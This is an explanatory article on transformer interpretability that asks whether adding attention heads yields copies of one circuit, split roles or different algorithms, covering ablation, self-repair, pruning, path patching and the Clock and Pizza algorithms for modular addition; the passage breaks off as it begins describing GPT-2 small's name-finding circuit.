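# Do More Attention Heads Give a Transformer Copies of the Same Circuit or a Different Algorithm?

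## Attention heads, circuits and what it means to add heads

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and makes predictions, usually of the next token. Almost every current language model is one. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which run side by side and carry information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with eight heads in each layer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96.

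Much of what researchers know about how transformers work internally comes from models with relatively few heads. Whether those findings carry over to models with more heads depends on what the additional heads do. They could repeat a computation the smaller model already performed, divide it among themselves, or make a different computation possible. Which of these happens may well vary with the task and with how the model was enlarged.

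### What one head computes

Each token position *i* has a running vector $x_i$, whose length $d_{model}$ (the residual width) stays the same through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every head adds its output to it, as does the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that follows the heads in each layer and processes each position separately.

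A head first multiplies the residual vectors by three learned matrices to get queries $q_i = W_Q x_i$, keys $k_j = W_K x_j$ and values $v_j = W_V x_j$. These are short vectors, and their length $d_{head}$ is the head size. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* sets the attention weight:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_{head}})}$$

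The sum in the denominator runs over every position that *i* may read, which in a language model means *i* itself and everything before it. This operation is the softmax: the exponentials make all the weights positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix $W_O$ maps the average back up to the residual width. The layer adds up the results of all its heads:

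$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i$$

Vaswani and colleagues write this as concatenating the head outputs and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the sum above, so the two forms are equivalent.

A head's behavior depends on its four matrices only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes from the positions it attends to. Both are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but their rank (the number of independent directions they can handle) is at most the head size. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input, so all of its nonlinearity comes from how those weights depend on the input.

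This separation limits what a single head can do. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in one-layer models that raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also raise the probability of the nonsensical "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit writes the same thing in both cases. Two heads could fix the error, with one attending from "in" and writing "mind" and the other attending from "at" and writing "bay".

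### Composition and the induction circuit

Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so none of them can use another's output. A head in a later layer can, and Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can alter the later head's queries (query composition), keys (key composition) or values (value composition). Query and key composition change where the later head attends. Value composition changes only what the later head moves, and the pair then acts like one extra "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns. Without composition, a two-layer attention-only model is equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads, but adding heads to a one-layer model never produces composition.

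The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the sequence contains A B and later reaches A again, the circuit predicts B.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each position some information about the token just before it. The position that holds B now also carries a record that A came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token, A, and its keys from those records. The best match is the position of B. This is key composition.
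3. The head's OV circuit copies B, which raises the probability that B comes next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on memorised word pairs. Induction heads appear in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. One previous-token head and one induction head are enough for the circuit, though a trained model often forms several induction heads.

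A model can also predict B through a different sequence of operations. If it stores each token's position in the residual stream, an earlier head can attend from the current A to the previous A and copy its *position*. A later head then uses that position to form a query for the position after it. This is query composition, which Elhage and colleagues list as a second algorithm for induction. A circuit is a particular set of heads and connections, and an algorithm is the sequence of operations they carry out. The algorithm can stay the same when the number of heads changes.

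### Two ways of raising the head count

"More heads" is ambiguous because a designer must also choose the head size. The usual convention fixes the residual width and divides it by the number of heads, so each head shrinks. The alternative fixes the head size, so the model has to grow. For the original transformer, which has a width of 512 and 8 heads of size 64, doubling the number of heads can mean any of the following.

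| | Heads | Head size | Residual width | Parameters per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 64 | 512 | 1.05 million |
| Fixed width | 16 | 32 | 512 | 1.05 million |
| Fixed head size, width grows | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 4.2 million |
| Fixed head size, width unchanged | 16 | 64 | 512 | 2.1 million |

At fixed width, models with different numbers of heads have the same parameter count, which makes the comparison fair, but adding heads also makes each head smaller. Vaswani and colleagues tested this at width 512 on English-to-German translation, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. One head of size 512 scored 24.9, 8 heads of 64 and 16 heads of 32 both scored 25.8, and 32 heads of 16 scored 25.4. In *Cascaded Head-colliding Attention*, Zheng, Wu and Kong (2021) used a smaller German-to-English dataset, and their scores instead fell steadily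 from 34.53 with 4 heads to 33.17 with 32.

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, attribute the decline to the shrinking heads. They proved that a head can produce every possible attention pattern over a sequence of *n* tokens only if its size is at least *n*. BERT-Large, a language model of width 1,024 that trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, meets that condition with 8 heads but not with 16. Its score on a question-answering test fell slightly, from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32. However, the theorem concerns arbitrary patterns, and a head that always attends to the previous token can be much smaller.

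Smaller heads can be an advantage. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many token-to-token relations a layer can store when the total key dimension (heads times head size) is fixed. When there are many more items than residual dimensions, the items overlap in the residual stream, and relations within the same head interfere with each other. Splitting the key dimension among more heads puts fewer relations in each and reduces the interference, even when every token has only one target to attend to. Changing the number of heads at fixed width therefore changes at least three things: the number of separate attention patterns, the rank available to each, and the interference within each head.

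Holding the head size fixed keeps heads from shrinking as more are added, but it also adds parameters. The largest model of Vaswani and colleagues had 16 heads of size 64 at width 1,024, and it scored 26.4 against the base model's 25.8. It also had 213 million parameters instead of 65 million, a wider MLP, and three times as many training steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra heads caused the gain. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the width at 512 and added heads of size 128. Performance improved from 89.6 with 8 heads to 90.95 with 32, while the parameters grew from 168 million to 319 million.

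Whether extra heads can be copies also depends on whether the head size stays fixed. If it does, the larger model contains the smaller one, and setting the additional heads' outputs to zero recovers it. A model with 16 heads of size 32 does not in general contain a model with 8 heads of size 64, because a QK circuit of rank 64 does not fit into a head of size 32. Its heads may have to do something different simply because they are smaller.

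### Four things extra heads can do

*Redundant copies* are heads that attend to the same tokens and write the same information, so removing some of them reduces the model's performance only slightly.

A *split role* is one job that several heads share, each supplying part of the output, so removing any of them harms performance. Attention patterns alone cannot distinguish a split role from redundancy, although Zheng and colleagues, for instance, describe heads as redundant when they attend to the same regions of the sequence. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports that two heads in a four-head model that adds five-digit numbers have perfectly overlapping attention patterns. But removing either one raises the error, which indicates that they split a task. Removing heads, called ablation, is the usual test, though it can mislead when other heads make up for the loss.

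A head is *idle* on a task when it contributes nothing that the task uses, though it may be useful on another. Elhage and colleagues observed that when nothing matches a head's query, the head often attends to a default token whose value vector is small, so even a strong attention weight moves almost no information.

A *different algorithm* is a change in the sequence of operations. In the other three cases, the sequence stays the same and only the assignment of heads to steps changes. The larger model may use a new algorithm to compute a function that the smaller one could not compute at all, or both may compute the same function in different ways, as with the two forms of induction. Different heads in a single widened model can show different outcomes.

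### Why one head can become two

Copies and split roles come easily because the layer adds its heads together. Take two heads with the same attention weights *A* but different OV circuits, $W^1_{OV}$ and $W^2_{OV}$. Their joint output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W^1_{OV} x_j + \sum_j A_{ij} W^2_{OV} x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W^1_{OV} + W^2_{OV})\, x_j$$

Two heads can replace any single head if they share its attention pattern and their OV circuits sum to the original. There are infinitely many ways to do this. For example, each head can write the full message at half strength, which makes them near-copies, or each can write a different half of the message, which splits the role. The model's predictions are identical either way, so its prediction error cannot favour one arrangement. The distinction between copying and splitting the role is also a matter of degree, because losing a half-strength copy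 halves the signal, and how much that hurts depends on how much more signal there was than the model needed.

Two heads with the same attention pattern can move more information between tokens than one. A single head can carry at most $d_{head}$ dimensions of information from one token to another, and Elhage and colleagues note that models sometimes use an additional head with the same pattern to get past that limit.

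### Why two heads can do what one cannot

The equation also implies that two heads that always attend in the same way can do nothing that a single, sufficiently large head could not. Anything more has to come from heads with different attention weights, which is why it matters that each head has its own softmax with its own denominator. Adler makes the related point that if a layer added up attention scores across heads, with no nonlinearity, many heads would be equivalent to one.

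The smallest example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. If a head attends 99 times as strongly to a 1 as to a 0 and outputs the share of its attention that falls on 1s, its output is 0 when neither bit is 1, 0.99 when one is, and 1 when both are, which is nearly OR. If a second head outputs the same share but attends 99 times as strongly to a 0 as to a 1, it gives 0, 0.01 and 1, which is nearly AND. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0, 0.98 and 0, which is nearly XOR.

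No single head can do this if the model reads the answer off its output with a linear threshold. In *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, Hsu and Xu (2026) recount the argument that the head's output for the mixed inputs (0,1) and (1,0) lies on the line segment between its outputs for (0,0) and (1,1). A linear threshold cannot put a point between the ends of a segment on one side and both ends on the other, so making the head wider or more precise does not help.

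Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, worked out the general form for a single attention layer that reads bits and answers at a fixed query token. Each head contributes one fraction, whose numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of the bits plus a constant:

$$\phi(x) = \frac{A^T x + b}{C^T x + d}$$

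Here *A* and *C* are lists of coefficients, and the denominator is always positive. To test whether one such fraction exceeds a threshold, we can multiply through by the denominator, which leaves a weighted sum of bits to compare with a constant. A single head therefore computes exactly the functions that a single linear threshold computes. With two heads, clearing the two different denominators produces products of two bits, which XOR requires.

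Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that for every *k*, *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits (whether the number of 1s is odd) but not of *k* + 1 bits, even with unlimited width and numerical precision. Once the denominators are cleared, the decision depends on the sign of a sum of terms that each involve at most *k* bits, so each term leaves out at least one of the *k* + 1 bits. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the term. If the sum is added up over all inputs, with a plus sign when the number of 1s is even and a minus sign when it is odd, every term therefore cancels and the total is zero. A correct parity detector would give a positive total.

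Some tasks need only one head, but a second head lets the layer use a smaller value dimension or fewer bits. Hsu and Xu studied a layer whose output must let linear classifiers read off both the smallest and the largest number in a list. Two heads can do this with a value dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the range of numbers. For a list of *n* numbers drawn from a wide enough range, a single head needs a value dimension or a number of bits that grows at least like the square root of *n*. Hsu and Xu also show that if a polynomial of degree *D* replaces the linear threshold, *H* heads can compute *n*-bit parity whenever *D* × *H* is at least *n*. An MLP after the attention layer may therefore reduce the number of heads needed.

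These theorems establish what a layer can represent, but training may not find it. Viswanathan and colleagues, however, started from a trained network, a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). A linear readout could barely recover parity from any single head's output, but recovered it almost perfectly from the heads' combined outputs.

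## Experiments that tell copied circuits from different algorithms

A proof about what one head can represent doesn't show how a trained model with eight heads uses them. To find out, researchers remove some of the heads, train a model with fewer heads, compare weights, or check the outputs for patterns that a particular algorithm would produce. These experiments give only indirect evidence about whether the heads are copies of one circuit or parts of a different algorithm. Removing a head shows whether the model depends on it, and training a smaller model shows whether fewer heads can learn the task.

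### Removing heads one at a time and together

The simplest ablation sets a head's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this noisy when they studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They used mean ablation instead, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, so it removes only what varies among those prompts. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on a different prompt.

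The choice of reference prompts affects how much information averaging removes. In each prompt of the task Wang and colleagues studied, two people (say Mary and John) go somewhere together, and John then hands something to an unnamed person. The model has to supply the missing name, Mary. Wang and colleagues averaged head outputs over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, and the "removed" heads would have kept passing on part of the answer.

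The number of heads removed at once also matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model must pick the right answer from several, and the strongest wrong answer always has a logit (the score that the final softmax turns into a probability) of 3. The right answer's logit is the sum of what two heads add to it, so the model is right whenever that sum exceeds 3. In one version of the model each head adds 4, and in the other each adds 2.

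| | Each head adds 4 | Each head adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 8, right | 4, right |
| Head 1 removed | 4, right | 2, wrong |
| Head 2 removed | 4, right | 2, wrong |
| Both removed | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |

In the left-hand model, either head suffices. Removing one head doesn't reduce accuracy, but removing both eliminates it, so an experimenter who removed heads only one at a time would conclude that neither did anything. In the right-hand model, both heads are required, so removing one reduces accuracy as much as removing both. The result also depends on the measure, because removing one head from the left-hand model leaves accuracy at 100% but cuts the correct answer's lead over the wrong answer from 5 to 1.

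The table doesn't show that the left-hand heads are copies and the right-hand heads split a role. The right-hand heads could attend to the same token and write exactly the same information, each at half the strength needed, or they could write different parts of the answer, such as the tens digit and the units digit. Removing one head and doubling the other's output can separate these cases. Half-strength copies pass this test because doubling one head's output of 2 restores the total of 4, whereas doubling the output of the tens-digit head doesn't supply the units digit. The XOR pair described earlier would also fail, because without the AND-like head, the remaining head computes something close to OR, which is wrong on one input in four however strongly that head writes.

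The left-hand pattern is just as ambiguous, because two heads that each suffice may reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a model could contain both forms of the induction circuit, one matching tokens and the other looking up positions. Removing either would leave performance unchanged, but removing both would destroy it, as with copies.

There are also too many sets of heads to test them all by joint ablation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and far more sets of three or more. Wang and colleagues tested whether their 26-head circuit accounted for the whole computation by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the damage. The damage was similar for random sets and for whole groups of heads with the same function. But when they searched for the sets that gave the largest difference, adding one head at a time, they found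 some where the circuit and the full model differed by as much as 87% of the original score. So a joint ablation that finds no hidden redundancy rules it out only for the sets tried.

Keep-only ablation removes every head in a layer except one head or group. In a two-head layer this is the same as a single ablation, but in larger layers the two can give very different impressions. Suppose that eight heads each add 1 to the right answer in the example above. Removing any one leaves 7, so each head looks dispensable, but keeping only one leaves 1, so each also looks useless on its own. Both results are correct, and the heads might still be identical. Keep-only ablation is good evidence when a head passes it, because that head can evidently do the job with what the rest of the model supplies. Failure is weaker evidence, because removing seven of eight heads gives the later layers inputs unlike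 any from training, and they may break for that reason alone.

### Heads that take over after damage

All of this assumes that the remaining heads behave as before, but in language models with many layers they often don't. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they removed all of the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, compensated for the loss. Of the eight backup name movers with the largest effect after the removal, four had behaved much like name movers before it, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the wrong name.

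Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would reward a model for having backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, and it also compensated for damage. So dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

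McGrath and colleagues compared two measurements of a layer's effect on a logit. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are very nearly a sum of contributions from every layer. A layer's *direct effect* is its own term in that sum. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the experimenter removes the layer and recomputes everything after it. The two would be equal if later layers didn't react, and one would expect the total effect to be larger if later layers depended on the missing output. On 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was usually smaller. Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the right answer. It also made the late MLP layers, which normally push the leading answer's logit down, push it down less. In the middle of the network, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the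 lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, while Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, using ordinary text from the models' training data. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in several model families. It was generally partial, but it varied a lot from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

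Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before the model produces logits, LayerNorm divides the residual vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the number as rough. The effect is stronger under zero ablation. When they zeroed one head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only the rescaling could compensate, the correct logit sometimes went up even though the head had been supporting it.

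Another part of the apparent repair comes from later components that were cancelling the head's output. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Similar cancellation seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which successive layers move the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer on average partly opposed the one before it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). The next layer also scaled its correction to the strength of the output it was correcting. A small drop after an ablation could therefore mean that later layers were already cancelling part of the head's output.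 Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this kind of cancellation is unlikely to explain the backup name movers.

A backup head differs from a copy that is always active, although the two can give the same accuracy results under ablation. In the example, suppose head 1 adds 4, while head 2 adds 0 when head 1 is working and 4 when head 1 is ablated. The model is right with both heads or either one alone, and wrong with neither, just as it was with the always-active pair. Only the direct effects differ. When head 1 is ablated, a copy's contribution stays the same, while a backup head's contribution jumps. An account of how the undamaged model solves the task has to include the copy but can leave out the backup.

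The distinction matters for head count because a head can respond to the loss of another only if it sits in a later layer. Heads added to the same layer cannot be backups for one another, so any redundancy among them is always active. Even then, rescaling and the MLP can hide some of the effect of removing a head.

"Backup" may also be a misleading name. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small move names on more general text. When they fed these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began moving names on the original task as well. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same cue, and whichever acts first removes it. Rushing and Nanda are cautious about this idea, partly because heads that do basic jobs, such as induction heads, did not seem to be repaired in the same way. Still, it suggests that some of a model's apparent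 spare capacity is used on other inputs.

### Pruning and retraining

In 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues, and separately Elena Voita and colleagues, reported that they could prune (permanently remove) many of the heads in trained transformers with little loss of performance. Pruning is a joint ablation that searches for a large set of heads the model can do without, so it is much stronger evidence of surplus than removing heads one at a time. It is weaker evidence of why the heads were surplus. They may have been copies, they may have been idle on the test task, or other components may have compensated for their removal.

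Pruning also doesn't show that a model trained with only the surviving heads would have done as well, since heads may be useful during training and dispensable later. Liu, Liu and Han (2021), in *Multi-head or Single-head?*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They rearranged standard models by stacking heads from the same layer in successive layers, keeping the total number of heads the same and the number of parameters roughly the same. A translation model with 8 heads in each of its 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers became one with 48 encoder and 48 decoder layers, each with a single head.

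The stacked models, a 48-layer translation model and a 384-layer version of BERT-Large, both failed to train until Liu and colleagues used an initialization method designed to stabilize deep transformers. They then did better than the original models. The translation score rose from 27.9 to 28.4 BLEU, and the 384-layer model scored 87.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 86.3% for the original BERT-Large with 24 layers of 16 heads. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of parallel heads is stable training. That fits with the pruning results, but Liu and colleagues didn't prune anything, so they didn't show that a few heads are enough after training. Stacking also changes more than the arrangement of the heads, because it lets each head use the output of the one before it.

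Retraining a model with fewer heads directly tests whether the task needs the extra ones. If a one-head model reaches the same accuracy as an eight-head model, the other seven heads were unnecessary for that function, at least at that head size. Retraining can also distinguish a role split across heads from an algorithm that requires several heads. One sufficiently large head can carry a message that two heads had split between them, but no single head can learn XOR with a linear readout.

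A failed retraining run is weak evidence, however. The small model may lack the rank to carry enough information, or training may fail to find a solution that the model can represent. The stacked models' failure to train looked like a limit of single-head attention but turned out to be caused by initialization. A successful run can also mislead, because two models can both reach 100% accuracy with different algorithms.

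### Comparing weights and tracing connections

We can't tell whether an eight-head model contains copies of a smaller model's circuit by directly comparing the two models' QK and OV matrices. The directions of the residual stream have different meanings in each training run, and if the models' widths differ, the matrices also have different shapes.

The usual remedy is to express both circuits in terms of tokens, which all the models share. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into residual vectors and $W_U$ the one that turns residual vectors into logits. Then

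$$W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

give, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one attends to the other and how much attending to one raises the logit of the other. Wang and colleagues used a variant of the second expression on GPT-2 small. They passed names through each name mover's OV circuit and then to the logits, and the same name came out among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

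Comparing heads by their tables of token pairs works well when the heads read tokens mostly directly. In later layers, a head's queries and keys may depend mostly on what earlier heads wrote, which the table leaves out. Matching heads one to one can also find differences that don't matter, so the comparison has to first add up the OV circuits of heads with the same attention pattern. Heads with similar weights can still play different roles. GPT-2 small contains induction heads that match tokens and copy them in the usual way, but Wang and colleagues found that in the name task, later heads use their output mainly as a signal of where the repeated name first occurred.

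Path patching tests roles more directly by altering one connection at a time. The experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt and on a changed one, then runs the normal prompt again. In this third run, the experimenter replaces a chosen head's output with its value from the changed prompt, but only along the paths to a chosen destination, such as the queries of one later head. Other heads between the two keep their original outputs, and the model recomputes everything after the destination. If the answer gets worse, that connection carried information needed for the task.

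Path patching is the intervention best suited to distinguishing one sequence of operations from another. In the token-matching form of induction, the earlier head feeds the later head's keys, while in the position-lookup form it feeds the later head's queries. A single or joint ablation gives the same result for both. Path patching can show which input the connection goes through, regardless of how many heads share the job. However, it can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. If several heads feed the same destination, patching one of them may do little, as in the table above. Layers after the destination can also compensate, as they do after an ablation.

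### Signatures of two algorithms for modular addition

With an algorithm signature, researchers can compare a model's outputs with what each candidate algorithm predicts, without examining the heads. The best-studied case is modular addition, where the network has to compute $a + b$ and wrap around at some number $p$, as a clock does at 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with $p = 59$ and argued that they learn two different algorithms.

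Both start by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number *k* sets how many times the sequence of numbers winds around the circle. The Clock algorithm, which earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues had described, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
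$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Comparing the result with the position of each possible answer *c* on the circle gives the logit

$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, and lands inside the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

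The direction of this midpoint encodes half the required angle, but the factor in front may be negative, which would flip the direction. An MLP can get around the sign by taking absolute values. Measure the midpoint's extent along some direction $wu/2$ and at right angles to it, take the absolute value of each, and subtract. With $t = w(a+b-u)/2$, the result is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\left(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\right) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-u)$$

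because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Doing this for $u = 0$ and for the *u* a quarter-turn further on gives the cosine and sine of the full angle, each multiplied by the same factor. Comparing them with each answer *c* as before yields

$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The two formulas favor the same answer, but with different strength. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both come to 1. The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7, whose inputs are neighbors, and 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, whose inputs are opposite each other, the Pizza gives every answer a logit of 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of *k*, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer on another.

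Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements. *Gradient symmetricity* asks whether a small change to the embedding of *a* affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of *b*. It is the average, over a set *S* of triples (*a*, *b*, *c*), of the cosine similarity between the two gradients:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a}, \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

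The Pizza's output depends only on the sum $E_a + E_b$, so its gradients with respect to $E_a$ and $E_b$ are identical and their average similarity is 1. Differentiating the Clock's formula gives two gradients separated by an angle of $w(a-b)$, and their similarity averages to zero over all pairs of inputs.

*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. The experimenter computes the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs with the same difference, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula, pairs with the same difference have similar logits and the result is near 0. If the difference is irrelevant, the result is near 1.

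The two example networks differed only in their attention. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, in which every head always gave both inputs equal weight.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 99% | 0.17 | Pizza |
| Ordinary attention | 33% | 0.85 | Clock |

As a further check, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to all of its logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance. The Clock formula explained 75%, which would have looked like good support for it without the Pizza formula for comparison. The other network's 33% is well above the zero that the Clock formula implies, so that network may not be a pure Clock.

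Zhong and colleagues then varied the model's width, from 32 to 512, and its *attention rate* across many training runs. The attention rate sets the blend of constant and learned attention weights, from 0 (entirely constant) to 1 (ordinary attention). Low rates produced Pizza networks and high rates produced Clock networks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher rates in wider models, so at an intermediate rate, widening the model could switch it from Clock to Pizza. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, whose weights remain single numbers however wide the vectors are. At width 1,024, they got a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention after several tries.

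The bigger models in these experiments seem to learn a different algorithm, but not because they have more heads. Every transformer had four heads, each a quarter of the model's width, so going from width 32 to 512 enlarged each head from 8 dimensions to 128 and the MLP from 128 hidden units to 2,048. The number of heads could hardly have mattered in the constant-attention networks, because all four heads attend identically and together do what one large enough head would do. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the Clock and Pizza formulas don't apply to the others.

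### When two algorithms count as one

Researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets you find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves an evenly spaced set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons in the trained networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron responds to a wave of one frequency and fires when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. One frequency leaves many candidates,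 but several together single out the answer. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs all followed that trend. In most training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of the predicted form did not reduce accuracy.

This account allows the Clock and the Pizza to compute the waves differently, and McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits can be very different. In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further, arguing that networks with ordinary attention don't implement the Clock in practice. They looked at the inputs to the MLP's neurons, which should already differ between the two algorithms. In the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, those inputs formed the same flat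 disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair (*a*, *b*) activated each neuron most. In both types it was usually a pair with *a* close to *b*.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network have a lot in common in their first layer, and that the label "Clock" overstated how cleanly ordinary attention adds angles, but it is weaker evidence that nothing differs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the older signatures to their own networks, neither signature always separated the two types, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity were still far apart. The statistical distance between the types was about 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, compared with 0.03 for the location of the neurons' peaks. They also found some neurons in the ordinary-attention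 networks that respond partly to the sum of the inputs, which they attributed to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Constant attention is linear, so it can't contribute this effect.

So the answer depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the solution. They place the solution their networks share at the first level. The networks could still differ at the second, where the Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages and takes absolute values. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that difference too, and the measurements at that level are mixed.

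The same ambiguity arises when comparing models with different numbers of heads. Suppose a two-head model and an eight-head model both continue repeated sequences. They run the same algorithm if we describe it as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed". But if one matches tokens through its keys and the other looks up positions through its queries, they run different algorithms at the level of operations, and path patching could show the difference. Even if their operations are identical, their weights may have nothing in common head by head. A claim about whether extra heads changed the algorithm therefore has to name its level of description, which here is the sequence of operations.

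## Finding the right name with one head, two heads or two layers

Models small enough to analyze completely can also do the name task from the last section. Researchers call it indirect object identification, because the missing name ("Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") is the indirect object of the second clause. A model can solve it by picking the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small does this with a circuit that runs through several layers. Two heads in a single layer can also do it, but one head apparently can't.

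### How GPT-2 small finds the name

Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Working backwards from the logits with path patching, they found three main steps:

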